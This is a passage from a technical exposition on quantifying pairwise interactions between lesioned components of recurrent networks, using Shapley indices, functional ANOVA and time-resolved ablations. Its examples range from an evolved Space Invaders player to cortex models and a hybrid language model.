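1. merges A and B into one block, which is always either wholly intact or wholly ablated, and calculates its Shapley value;
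2. calculates the Shapley value of A with B permanently ablated;
3. calculates the Shapley value of B with A permanently ablated;
4. subtracts the second and third values from the first.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) call this pairwise causal interaction analysis and use it on a network that plays the video game Space Invaders. *IBD*, a method for detecting hidden triggers in deep networks, applies the same formula to parts of an input.

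In the three-block example, the merged pair AB has a Shapley value of 1, because restoring it raises performance from 0 to 1 whether or not C is intact. With B ablated, performance is 1 only if both A and C are intact, so A's value is 1/2. With A ablated, B's value is 0. The result for A and B is therefore 1 - 1/2 - 0 = 1/2. For B and C, all three values are 1/2, so the result is 1/2 - 1/2 - 1/2 = -1/2. Both results match the Shapley interaction index.

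They always match. Each of the three calculations involves n - 1 blocks, namely the n - 2 others and either the merged pair or one of its members. A set T of other blocks therefore has the same weight in all three:

|T|! (n - |T| - 2)! / (n - 1)!

For that set, the recursion subtracts the contributions of A alone and B alone from the contribution of the merged pair:

[v(T with A and B) - v(T)] - [v(T with A) - v(T)] - [v(T with B) - v(T)]

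= v(T with A and B) - v(T with A) - v(T with B) + v(T)

This is the interaction term I(T). Summing it over all sets T with the weights above gives the Shapley interaction index.

The recursion has the same sign as I = L_A + L_B - L_AB, so no conversion is necessary, even though it subtracts the individual contributions from the joint one. L_A is what A contributes with B intact, whereas the recursion uses what A contributes with B ablated. If A and B depend on each other, the individual contributions in the recursion are small and the result is positive.

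A negative interaction can have causes other than backup. Kaufman and colleagues reanalyzed neuron ablations in the worm *C. elegans* and found a negative interaction between the neuron pairs ASE and ASH for three of four chemical attractants. ASE was the most important pair for reaching the attractant, but ASH on average hindered the worm. ASE contributed less when ASH was intact, which they attribute to suppression.

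### The number of runs

Computing an exact Shapley value requires measuring performance under all 2^n masks. An exact interaction index for a single pair requires the same measurements, because each of the 2^(n-2) sets of other blocks needs four runs. With ten blocks, that is 1,024 runs, compared with 56 for the four-run comparison of all 45 pairs in the otherwise intact network. The same 1,024 measurements are enough to compute every interaction index for every pair, as well as the functional ANOVA.

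Each additional block doubles the number of runs, so exact calculation with single units as blocks is possible only in very small networks. The LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues has 1,300 units, so the number of possible masks has 392 digits. Dividing the units into ten blocks of 130 would reduce the number of runs to 1,024. Kaufman and colleagues also grouped units, treating the left and right neurons of each type as one element. This reduced sixteen neurons to eight pairs, and 65,536 masks to 256. Even so, they had measurements for only 31 masks and predicted the rest with a regression that explained 65% to 80% of the variance, depending on the attractant.

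Grouping hides any interactions inside a block. If B and C form one block in the three-block example, the analyst finds an interaction of +1 between that block and A, but no sign that B and C replace each other.

When there are too many blocks for exact calculation, analysts can sample random orders. One order gives a contribution for every block from n + 1 runs, one with the network fully ablated and one after each restoration. For a pair, each random order of the merged pair and the other blocks gives one set T, for which the analyst makes four runs. The number of orders needed depends on the network. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* compared Shapley values from 1,000 orders with values from 10,000 and found a correlation of 1. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orders for single elements but only 100 for pairs, because every pair needs several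 Shapley values. Using a tenth as many orders makes the random error about three times as large.

Faith-Shap can be cheaper to estimate because it is a regression, and every run informs all of its terms. Tsai and colleagues counted the runs needed to bring the average squared error of the pair terms below 0.001. Their blocks were input features, not parts of a network:

| | Text model, 15 words | Marketing model, 17 features |
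|---|---|---|
| All masks | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Shapley interaction | 3,960 | 10,422 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |

Another option is to fit a simpler function to some of the runs and calculate the indices from it. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) uses a compressed form of the table of coefficients, for which the amount of computation grows polynomially with n. The results are exact for the fitted function. If that function is wrong by at most ε on any mask, the pair index is wrong by at most 4ε, so errors that seem small next to total performance may still be much larger than a weak interaction.

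Dhamdhere and colleagues first selected a few influential features with a faster method and then calculated exact indices among them. For ablations, selecting blocks by their single losses would be a mistake. In the three-block example, B and C have single losses of zero, so this rule would discard both blocks and therefore every interaction in the network. Selecting by Shapley value would keep both, because each has a value of 1/6.

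### Comparison with functional ANOVA

The functional ANOVA coefficient of a pair is also an average of interaction terms, and it depends on q, the probability that a block is intact. Tsai and colleagues collect formulas that express three other indices as averages of this coefficient over q from 0 to 1. The Shapley interaction index weights all values of q equally. The Shapley-Taylor index uses the weight 2(1 - q), which gives more weight to heavily ablated networks, and the pair term of Faith-Shap uses 6q(1 - q), which gives more weight to networks with about half their blocks intact.

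For A and B in the example, the coefficient is 1 - q, the probability that C is ablated. Its plain average is 1/2 and its average with weight 2(1 - q) is 2/3, as before.

With four blocks, the total weight that each method gives to the states of the two blocks outside the pair is

| | Neither intact | One intact | Both intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four runs in the intact network | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
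| Shapley-Taylor | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Functional ANOVA, q = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Functional ANOVA, q = 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The differences grow with the number of blocks. With ten blocks and q = 0.5, functional ANOVA gives 71% of the weight to masks with three, four or five of the eight other blocks intact, compared with 33% for the Shapley interaction index. All eight are intact in 0.4% of masks, but the Shapley interaction index gives this state 11% of the weight.

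The methods can therefore rank pairs differently when the interaction between two blocks depends on the state of the others. In the three-block example, the Shapley interaction index and functional ANOVA with q = 0.5 both give interactions of equal size for A and B and for B and C. The Shapley-Taylor index ranks A and B first. Functional ANOVA with q = 0.9 gives coefficients of 0.1 for A and B and -0.9 for B and C. Because variance depends on the square of the coefficient, the share of variance for B and C is 81 times as large as that for A and B.

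Long chains produce a similar reversal. Suppose that eight of ten blocks form a chain that adds 1 to performance only if all eight are intact, and that the other two, X and Y, add 0.05 when both are intact. The Shapley interaction index is 1/7, or 0.14, for two blocks in the chain, compared with 0.05 for X and Y. The coefficient in functional ANOVA with q = 0.5 is only 1/64, or 0.016, for two blocks in the chain, because a random mask nearly always removes at least one of the other six. X and Y then rank first, although the chain contributes far more to the intact network's performance. The Shapley-Taylor index also ranks X and Y first, since it gives a pair in the chain only 1/28, or 0.036.

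If there are few enough blocks to run every mask, an analyst can report the average interaction term separately for each number of other blocks intact, rather than rely on a single set of weights. For two blocks in the chain, this average is zero when fewer than six of the eight other blocks are intact, 1/28 when six are, 1/4 when seven are and 1 when all eight are. For X and Y, it is 0.05 regardless of how many other blocks are intact.

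## Lesion experiments on small recurrent networks

The worked examples use weights chosen to produce a known mechanism. In a trained or evolved network, the analyst has to infer the mechanism from the lesions. If the network is small, the analyst can lesion every part, alone and in combination, and inspect the activity to check the inference.

### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag studied a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays Space Invaders, a video game in which aliens descend the screen and fire at the player. A separate network reduced each screen image to six numbers. The player network received the numbers from two images at a time, because a single image does not show which way a shot is moving. Its 12 input neurons are labeled with negative numbers, and its six output neurons represent the possible actions.

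An evolutionary algorithm produced the network by changing weights, neurons and connections over many generations, and the algorithm could create loops. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for human players, so it played poorly but had learned something. Its score fell to 175 when it received noise instead of game images, and to 129 when the researchers shuffled its weights.

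Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned a connection by stopping it from passing a signal, and lesioned a neuron by doing this to all its connections. They repeated each single lesion in 512 trials of 16 games. The most damaging single cut was to neuron 0's self-loop, its connection back to itself. Yet lesioning neuron 0, which disabled all 11 of its connections including the self-loop, did no harm. An analyst who lesioned only whole neurons would have concluded that neuron 0 hardly mattered.

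The researchers then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most influential, mainly because of its self-loop. The connection from input neuron -4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had made little difference. So, on average, cutting this connection improved the score when other parts were also missing.

For pairs of connections, they used the merged-pair recursion, which has the same sign as I. The self-loop and the connection from -4 had the strongest positive interaction of all pairs.

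The activity of the neurons explains why. Neuron 0 represents "no action". Input neuron -4 excites it, and its self-loop inhibits it whenever it becomes active, so neuron 4, which represents a frequently chosen action, normally wins. Without the self-loop, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player does nothing too often. Without the connection from -4, neuron 0 never becomes active enough to win, so the self-loop has nothing to suppress.

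A simplified version shows the sign of the interaction. Suppose that neuron 0 receives a constant input of 1 from neuron -4 and adds -0.5 times its own previous activity. It settles at 0.67, because 1 - 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.67. A competing action has an activity of 0.8. Performance is 1 if that action wins and 0 if neuron 0 wins.

| | Activity of neuron 0 | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Both connections intact | 0.67 | 1 |
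| Input from -4 cut | 0 | 1 |
| Self-loop cut | 1 | 0 |
| Both cut | 0 | 1 |

The single losses are 1 for the self-loop and 0 for the input, and the joint loss is 0, so I = 1 + 0 - 0 = +1. In the evolved network, cutting both connections also restored the score, so I for this pair roughly equals the loss from cutting the self-loop alone. If that cut had reduced the score to the level of random play, for example, I would be 337 - 148 = 189 points.

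The joint loss here is close to zero. In a chain, which a positive I often indicates, it would equal the larger single loss. The interaction would also remain under any order-preserving rescaling of the score, because cutting the input doesn't change the score while the self-loop is intact but raises it once the self-loop is cut.

### Paradoxical lesion effects

Neuroscientists call it a paradoxical lesion effect when a second lesion restores a function that the first one impaired. The best-known example is the Sprague effect, first described in cats and later in humans. One theory is that competing regions inhibit each other, and a single lesion upsets the balance between them. Fakhar and Hilgetag show that a network with one inhibitory loop and two competing outputs can produce such an effect without relearning after the damage.

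Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, included a symmetrical version in simulations based on the lesions of 581 stroke patients. They did not simulate a recurrent network. Instead, they assigned each patient a score by a fixed rule about two brain regions, and tested whether different methods could identify those regions. Applying the interaction term to their rules gives

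| Rule | Both intact | One lesioned | Both lesioned | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy: both regions needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Redundancy: either region is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| Mutual inhibition: regions must match | 1 | 0 | 1 | +2 |
| Graded redundancy: average of the two | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Under mutual inhibition, each single loss is 1 and the joint loss is 0, so I is twice as large as for two regions that depend on each other. The last rule is additive, even though Zavaglia and colleagues call it redundant. Readers therefore need to know the rule behind a label such as "redundancy" to infer the sign of I.

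### Limits of the Space Invaders experiment

The evidence for the strongest pair is good because Fakhar and Hilgetag could trace the effect in the neurons' activity, but the evidence for weaker pairs is less secure. They sampled only 100 orders for the pairwise analysis and kept interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean. The 51 connections form 1,275 pairs, and about 58 of these would pass the cut-off even if the estimates were only normally distributed noise. The researchers call the threshold arbitrary and note that it affects how many paradoxical effects they found.

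The experiment also covers only one network, and its key mechanism is inefficient. Evolution added a loop to suppress the harmful input to neuron 0 when it could have deleted that input. Networks trained by other methods may contain fewer such mechanisms.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also calculated how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activities. The lesions that changed them most also tended to lower the score most, which seemed to confirm the single-lesion ranking. But the size of the change was unrelated to the Shapley values, so the two measures may have agreed because both rely on single lesions.

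A game score also combines the results of many decisions. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the Shapley analysis to networks with many outputs and applies it to a network that generates images of faces.

### A semantic network in two halves

In patients, damage to one side of the brain often has mild effects, whereas damage to both sides can be devastating, even when the total damage seems similar. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues (2013) built a recurrent network to test whether this difference could arise without any special biological mechanism.

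The network learned to associate the names, descriptions and visual features of 48 objects, such as birds and tools. Its 64 hidden units lay between the verbal and visual layers and were divided into a left and a right half. The network had 90% of the possible connections within each half, but only 10% of those between the halves. It processed each object over seven intervals. The input was present for three and absent for the remaining four, so the network had to complete the pattern through its own connections.

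The researchers trained ten networks from different random starting weights and tested them on two tasks. In the naming task, a network had to activate the right name for a picture. In the matching task, it was given a name and had to pick the right picture from eight objects in the same category. The researchers then deleted connections at random in one or both halves of each network. When they damaged only one half, they doubled the probability of deletion to keep the total damage about the same, so deleting all the connections of one half corresponds to deleting 50% in each.

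Damage to both halves impaired both tasks far more than damage to one half, and the gap widened as the damage increased. Even a complete lesion of one half had a relatively small effect, especially if the network was retrained somewhat afterwards. The difference was also large without retraining, so relearning cannot be the main explanation.

### The magnitude-weighted cosine

To explain the result, Schapiro and colleagues built a feedforward version, with separate input and output layers and no connections within or between the hidden halves. Damage to both halves was still worse than damage to one.

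In this version, an object's name and its picture each produce a pattern of inputs to the hidden units. To match them, the network needs the two patterns to be similar. The researchers measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for patterns at right angles. Let n be the pattern from the name and p the pattern from the picture, with subscripts for the two halves, and let c_L and c_R be the cosines within each half. The cosine across both halves is

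cos(n, p) = (|n_L| |p_L| c_L + |n_R| |p_R| c_R) / √[(|n_L|² + |n_R|²)(|p_L|² + |p_R|²)]

where |n_L| is the length, or magnitude, of the left part of n. A half with weak patterns therefore has little influence on the overall cosine.

Damage both distorts and weakens the patterns. In the simulations, leaving a fraction R of the incoming connections reduced the cosine in that half to about R times its original value, and the length of each pattern to about √R times its original length. If both halves started with equally strong patterns and cosines of 1, the overall cosine becomes

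(R_L² + R_R²) / (R_L + R_R)

which gives

| Total removed | Left half keeps | Right half keeps | Overall cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 50% | 0.83 |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

When only one half is damaged, the overall cosine is lowest, at 0.83, when that half keeps about 41% of its connections. Further damage to that half raises the cosine again because its distorted patterns become weaker. When the right half loses all its connections, it sends no distorted signal and the left half determines the result.

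This explanation requires only that the two halves contribute to a common pattern, so it does not depend on recurrence. But recurrence adds to the damage, because distorted activity passes through damaged connections again at each interval and becomes more distorted. Few connections link the halves, so most of this extra distortion stays on the damaged side.

Deleting whole units leads to a different conclusion about the role of recurrence. In the feedforward version, deleting units from one half or from both had the same effect on average. In a recurrent version with 400 hidden units and no connections between the halves, deleting units from both was worse than deleting them from one. This difference disappeared when the researchers ran the undamaged recurrent network and left the same numbers of units out of the analysis afterwards. The effect of deleting units therefore came from changes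 in the remaining units' activity, rather than from the loss of information that only the deleted units carried.

### Equal damage is a different test

Schapiro and colleagues compared one-sided and two-sided lesions with the same total damage, rather than a joint loss with the sum of its single losses. For lesions that each remove half of one side's connections, the simplified formula gives

| | Right half intact | Right half keeps 50% |
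|---|---|---|
| Left half intact | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Left half keeps 50% | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The single losses are 0.17 each and the joint loss is 0.50, so I is about -0.17. Both tests detect something here, but either can do so when the other does not.

Suppose the two halves contribute separately, and removing 50% of either half's connections lowers performance by 0.4, while removing all of them lowers it by 0.5. Removing 50% of the connections in each half then lowers performance by 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the complete loss of one half. Two-sided damage is worse even though I is zero, because the first 50% of damage to each half lowers performance more than the second.

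Now suppose the loss is the square of the total damage, (d_L + d_R)², where d_L and d_R are the fractions removed from each half. Completely damaging one half gives a loss of 1, and so does damaging both halves by 50%, so the equal-damage test shows no difference. But damaging only one half by 50% gives a loss of 0.25, so I is 0.25 + 0.25 - 1 = -0.5.

The experiment by Schapiro and colleagues also suggests a superadditive joint loss. They extended two-sided damage to 100%, which leaves the network only able to guess, whereas a complete lesion of one hidden half has a relatively small effect. The joint loss exceeds the sum of the single losses if each single lesion causes less than half of the possible loss. However, they measured performance as accuracy, and accuracy near its ceiling can make even additive contributions look redundant.

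Diffuse damage is not always more harmful than local damage. *Recovery from disorders of consciousness* (2026) compares local and diffuse lesions of the same size in a network of spiking neurons. When the lesions removed 21% of the neurons, performance was 0.83 after local lesions and 0.71 after diffuse ones. At 7%, it was 0.78 after local lesions and 0.87 after diffuse ones, though that difference was not statistically significant. In larger networks, local lesions of small to moderate size were significantly more harmful than diffuse ones.

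### Models with many brain areas

Some models of the cortex represent each brain area as a block in a large recurrent network, with connections between areas set from anatomical data. Researchers have lesioned several of these models during working-memory tasks, in which activity must continue after a stimulus ends.

In a model of the mouse cortex, *Cell type-specific connectome predicts distributed working memory activity in the mouse brain* (2024), silencing one of seven "core" areas lowered the average firing rate of the other memory areas by 15%. Silencing all seven lowered it by 48%. The additive prediction is 7 × 15 = 105%, so the joint loss is subadditive. A floor on firing rates cannot explain this, because about half of the activity remained. A more likely reason is that the core areas form loops with each other. Silencing any area in a loop interrupts the loop, so the sum of the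 single losses counts the same loop several times. The comparison is approximate, because the average excludes the silenced areas and so covers a different set of areas in each run.

The model also has "readout" areas, which are active during the memory period but have little effect on the rest of the network. Silencing one lowered the average by only 3%. The effect grew when the researchers silenced two, three or four together, and they define "second-order core areas" as readout areas that have a strong effect only in combination with another. But even four readout areas had less effect than a single core area, or roughly 15%. A joint loss that grows with the number of blocks is evidence of interaction only if it grows faster than the sum of the separate losses. Four separate losses of 3% add up to 12%, so on average the interaction can account for only a few percentage points.

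In a model of the macaque cortex, *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory* (2021), the sign of the interaction appears to depend on the task. The researchers ranked frontal areas by the damage from single lesions and then lesioned the top two, 46d and 8B, together. This abolished memory activity throughout the cortex, although neither lesion alone had done so. In contrast, removing all ten parietal areas left enough activity to identify the remembered stimulus. With a distracting stimulus during the memory period, lesioning either 46d or 8B alone was enough to make the network fail on every trial. Scoring 1 if the memory survives and 0 if it does not gives

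| | Both intact | One lesioned | Both lesioned | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 1 | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| Distractor | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Either area alone seems to be enough for the easy task, but the hard task seems to require both. Plausibly, the memory requires a certain amount of support from the frontal areas, and a distractor raises that amount. The all-or-nothing score exaggerates the change, so using firing rates instead might give a smaller interaction, or even one with a different sign.

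*Mechanisms of distributed working memory in a large-scale network of macaque neocortex* (2022) compares two versions of another macaque model. In one, the top areas can each maintain activity on their own, and no feedback connections link the areas. Briefly silencing area 9/46d erased its memory but did not affect area 8B. In the other version, the areas depend on each other to maintain activity. Area 9/46d recovered its memory after being briefly silenced because the other areas still held it. Inhibiting four frontal areas together for one second ended the memory everywhere.

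This resembles the recovery of one hemisphere in the mouse experiments and suggests a superadditive joint loss. A full test would also require briefly silencing each of the other three areas alone. In a version of the model with stronger connections within areas, silencing randomly chosen areas for the whole trial reduced the number of active memory areas roughly in proportion to the number silenced. That looks additive, but averaging over random sets can hide strong interactions between particular areas.

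### Recurrent paths in language models

Some recent language models combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a state from one word to the next as a recurrent network does. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied one such model, Falcon-H1-0.5B, in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. Each of the model's 36 layers runs an attention path and a state-space path side by side and adds their outputs.

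On ordinary text, the model's average prediction error, measured as negative log-probability, was 1.73. It rose to 5.69 without the state-space paths and to 2.88 without the attention paths. If these effects were additive, removing both would raise the error to 1.73 + 3.96 + 1.15 = 6.84. Borobia and colleagues did not remove both kinds of path throughout the model, so these results cannot show whether the two interact.

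They removed each kind of path from the early, middle and late thirds of the model separately, so the thirds can be compared. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU for knowledge and HellaSwag for common sense. Guessing gives 25% on both.

| Path and test | Intact | Early removed | Middle removed | Late removed | Sum of losses | All removed | Joint loss |
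|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-space, MMLU | 56.8 | 25.5 | 45.4 | 53.8 | 45.7 | 22.4 | 34.4 |
| Attention, HellaSwag | 51.2 | 44.2 | 41.2 | 49.2 | 19.0 | 36.9 | 14.3 |

Both joint losses are subadditive, but the result for the state-space paths is not very informative, because accuracy had already fallen to chance when only the early third was removed. The attention result is well above chance, but its difference of 4.7 points is modest, since the random error of this combination of scores could be as large as 3 points with 2,000 questions. This result also concerns attention rather than the recurrent part of the model.

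### Cluster lesions in multitask networks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained recurrent networks on 15 related tasks. Some tasks required a response in the direction of a stimulus and others a response in the opposite direction, either at once or after a delay. They grouped units into clusters by the tasks and task periods in which the units' activity varied most. They then lesioned clusters in a 128-unit network by setting the output of the units in them to zero for the whole trial.

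Driscoll and colleagues found that lesioning one cluster of units impaired only tasks with a delayed response, while lesioning another mainly affected tasks that required a response in the direction opposite the stimulus. They linked these effects to "dynamical motifs", patterns of activity that several tasks share, such as a ring of stable states that can store any direction. Lesioning the delayed-response cluster left the network's stable states nearly unchanged during the stimulus but prevented the stored direction from reaching the output later.

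Such results show that the clusters have different roles, but they do not test whether the clusters interact. Suppose that a network performs a task with 90% accuracy, that lesioning cluster A reduces this to 60%, and that lesioning cluster B has no effect. The accuracy after lesioning both could still take very different values:

| Accuracy without A and B | I | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
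| 60% | 0 | B does not matter for this task |
| 30% | -30 points | B partly replaces A |
| 90% | +30 points | B causes the harm that A normally prevents |

The last row has the same pattern as the self-loop and the input from -4 in the Space Invaders network. Testing B on a second task would not reveal the joint loss on the first task, even if lesioning B impaired only the second, a pattern called a double dissociation. Saha and colleagues also test for double dissociation in their subspace ablations.

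Two of the six lesions that Driscoll and colleagues describe combine clusters. They lesioned two neighbouring clusters together for tasks that require storing a category, and another two for tasks that require storing a direction, because the boundaries between clusters depended on an arbitrary threshold. Lesioning each of the four clusters alone would provide the missing single-lesion effects needed to test whether each pair's joint effect is additive.

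*Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (2025) trained recurrent networks that reproduced animals' behaviour on a memory task, then silenced each cluster of units during different periods of a trial. Silencing the cluster that processes stimuli during a stimulus impaired performance. These lesions show when a cluster matters, but they do not test for interaction between clusters because each lesion silences only one.

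## How the interaction term changes from one time step to the next

Most of the lesion experiments reduce a whole run to a single score. But a recurrent network computes a new state at every step, so two blocks may interact at some steps but not others. An analyst can follow these changes more easily by keeping the sequence length T fixed and distinguishing the readout step t, when they measure the output, from the ablation step s, when they disable a block. An ablation at step s cannot affect any output before s.

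### The curve I(t)

If the analyst ablates blocks for the whole run and the network produces an output at every step, the usual four runs supply a value of v for every readout step. The interaction term becomes a curve:

I(t) = v_t(AB) - v_t(A) - v_t(B) + v_t(none)

where v_t is performance at step t. The curve needs no extra runs. However, if training rewarded only the answer at the last step, the earlier outputs may mean little.

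I(t) can change even if the relation between the blocks stays the same. Suppose that, in a network with fixed wiring and no memory, two unconnected blocks each send the same sine wave, with peaks of 1 and -1, to a unit that adds them and applies tanh. When both waves are near zero, tanh is nearly linear and I(t) is close to zero. I(t) is -0.56 when both waves are at 1 and +0.56 when both are at -1.

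The length of the ablation also matters, because with whole-run ablation a later readout means a longer ablation. In the linear two-unit network with cross-weights of 0.05, the ratio I / L_AB rises from 0.42 at step 10 to 0.93 at step 50. Now suppose that the analyst leaves the network intact at first and starts each ablation only d steps before the readout. The ratio is then

I / L_AB = 1 - (0.9 / 0.95)^d

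for every t. With d = 10 it is 0.42 at step 10 and still 0.42 at step 50. The rise in the whole-run ratio comes entirely from the longer ablation and not from any change in how the units work together.

### Each block at each step as a player

An analyst can locate an interaction in time by treating each block at each step as a separate player, in the game-theoretic sense used for Shapley values. For example, player A_3 is block A at step 3. Ablating it means replacing A's activity at that step only, then letting the network continue running. If steps are numbered from 0 and the readout is at step t, two blocks give 2(t + 1) players.

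The whole-run interaction term has a simple relation to these players. As with whole blocks, performance in any run is the sum of the Möbius coefficients a(S) of all sets S whose players are all intact. Therefore:

- v(AB) is the sum over all sets.
- v(A) is the sum over sets that contain no step of B.
- v(B) is the sum over sets that contain no step of A.
- v(none) is the coefficient of the empty set.

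Subtracting v(A) and v(B) from v(AB) removes every set that involves only one block, but it removes the empty set twice. Adding v(none) corrects this, which leaves

I = sum of a(S) over all sets S with at least one step of A and at least one step of B

The whole-run term includes every pure interaction between the two blocks, at any combination of steps, but not interactions between different steps of the same block. The identity also holds for nonlinear networks, as long as the analyst uses the same replacement value for a block at a given step in every run.

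The linear two-unit network has six players at t = 2. Each of the eight paths passes through one unit at each of the three steps, so each path has its own three-player coefficient, equal to its weight. The coefficients of the six paths that pass through both units add up to the whole-run I of 0.185. The pure coefficient of a pair such as A_0 and B_1 is zero, because those two players have no effect if both units are silent at step 2.

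Ablating only A_0 and B_1 instead measures the total weight of all paths that pass through both. The six such pair terms between the two units at t = 2 overlap. They add up to 0.37, exactly twice the whole-run I, because every path that visits both units contains two of these pairs. Single-step terms show when an interaction occurs, but they do not add up to the whole-run term.

In a linear network, a path adds the same amount to the output whichever other paths are intact. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) considers the nonlinear case, where fully describing one of k paths requires measuring its effect under all 2^(k-1) combinations of the other paths being intact or removed. The paper proposes a measure that accumulates gradients and takes less computation. In linear networks, this measure agrees with the effect of intervening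 on the path directly. In a small nonlinear example, it matches the path's Shapley value, while the effect of intervening on the path with the rest of the network intact does not.

When each player is one block at one time step, running every mask is rarely possible. At t = 20, two blocks A and B give 42 players and about 4.4 trillion masks. Measuring only the pair terms between A and B in the otherwise intact network takes 484 runs: one with nothing ablated, 42 with a single player ablated, and 441 with one step of each block ablated.

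Merging steps reduces the number of players. *TimeSHAP* (2020), a method for explaining the predictions of recurrent models, treats each event in the input sequence as a player. The paper also considers treating the hidden state as one player, which would give the entire past a single value without distinguishing between events. Whole-run ablation has the same limitation because it merges all steps of a block. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) offers an intermediate option for time series by making each player a group of variables over a segment of time. Both methods mask inputs, but an analyst can group the steps of a block in the same way. Two blocks and four segments give eight players, so 256 runs cover every mask.

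### Single-step ablations in the two-unit network

In the linear two-unit network, the output at step t is 2 × 0.95^t when both units are intact. Setting A to zero at step s halves the sum of the units. The sum is still multiplied by 0.95 at each later step, however the activity is divided between the units, so the output at t is 0.95^t. The single loss is therefore 0.95^t, regardless of s, and the same holds for B.

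If the analyst sets both units to zero at the same step, nothing remains, so the joint loss is 2 × 0.95^t. This equals the sum of the single losses, so I is zero. The losses add because no path can be in both units at the same step.

Now suppose that the analyst ablates A at step s and B at step s + k. In the k steps between, some of B's activity crosses into A. Ablating B leaves that part in place, so the joint loss is smaller than the sum. The weight of all paths from one unit to the other over k steps is (0.95^k - 0.85^k)/2, because the sum of the two units shrinks by a factor of 0.95 per step and their difference by a factor of 0.85. The interaction term is the product of three factors:

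- the activity of A at step s, 0.95^s
- the weight of the paths from A to B, (0.95^k - 0.85^k)/2
- the effect of B at step s + k on the output at t, 0.95^(t-s-k)

Multiplying them gives

I = 0.95^(t-k) (0.95^k - 0.85^k) / 2

At t = 20, each single loss is 0.358, and

| Steps between the ablations, k | I | I / single loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.120 | 0.34 |
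| 20 | 0.160 | 0.45 |

The last column depends on k but not on t. It is the fraction of the signal in A at the first ablation that is in B at the second, and it approaches one half as the signal spreads evenly between the blocks. A later readout reduces I and the single losses by the same factor. Varying the interval between the ablations therefore shows how quickly the blocks exchange signals, which a whole-run ablation cannot show.

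Ablating both blocks at the same step (k = 0) cannot change either block's activity at that step through the other, so any interaction must arise later, where the two signals meet in a nonlinear operation or at the readout. A nonzero interaction term at k = 0 is then evidence of nonlinearity, but only if the ablation lasts one step. Ablating both units of the linear network for two consecutive steps lets signals cross between those steps, and I at t = 20 is 0.038.

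The earlier tanh network with a self-weight of 1.2 and a cross-weight of 0.05, in which a briefly silenced unit recovers only if the other is intact, shows how a same-step interaction can develop. With both units intact, each settles at 0.71. The analyst silences one or both for a single step and then follows the output:

| Steps after the ablation | Each single loss | Joint loss | I |
|---|---|---|---|
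| 0 | 0.71 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.42 | -0.03 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.42 | -0.42 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.42 | -1.14 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 1.42 | -1.42 |

The effects add exactly at the ablation step, so an analyst who measured the output only then would conclude that the units contribute separately. An analyst who measured it twenty steps later would conclude that either unit can fully replace the other.

Researchers have begun to apply short ablations to trained recurrent networks. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, a 2026 conference paper, combines ablations in limited time windows with Jacobians, which describe how a small change in each unit's state affects every unit's next state. In networks trained on data from a visual task in mice, the method revealed contributions specific to certain moments that static analyses missed. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions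 and Local Linearization*, an earlier version from 2025, used a task that required a network to store a state and respond to changes of context. When the context switched, the group of units that held the memory stayed the same, while a separate gating group reorganized.

These slopes are related to I but do not replace it. Multiplying the Jacobians of k consecutive steps gives the influence of A on B over that interval, which corresponds to the middle factor in the formula for I. The correspondence is exact in a linear network, but in a nonlinear network the product describes small changes around the intact trajectory, and silencing a whole block may be a large change.

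### Shapley contributions at each readout step

*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) extends the lesion analysis of the Space Invaders network to outputs that change over time. It calculates a Shapley value for every unit at every readout step, so each unit's contribution is a time series. At each step, the values add up to the network's output.

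The researchers studied an echo state network, a recurrent network whose internal weights stay at their random initial values while only the readout learns. It had 36 units and learned to continue a chaotic time series. After training, it ran freely and received its own output as feedback. To lesion a unit, they set all its incoming and outgoing weights to zero for the whole run. They sampled random orderings of the units, as in the earlier Shapley analyses.

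A unit's activity was a poor guide to its contribution. Unit 32 contributed heavily to the output even though its activity stayed between -0.0003 and 0.007. The correlation between activity and contribution was positive, zero or negative, depending on the unit. The readout weights explain part of this mismatch, because a large weight amplifies a small signal. Fakhar and colleagues attribute the rest to nonlinear interactions between units, which change when other units are missing. The pattern was the same in 50 repetitions with different random seeds.

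For two blocks, time-resolved Shapley values are directly related to I(t). The Shapley value of A is the average of its effect with B intact, L_A, and its effect with B ablated, L_AB - L_B. This gives

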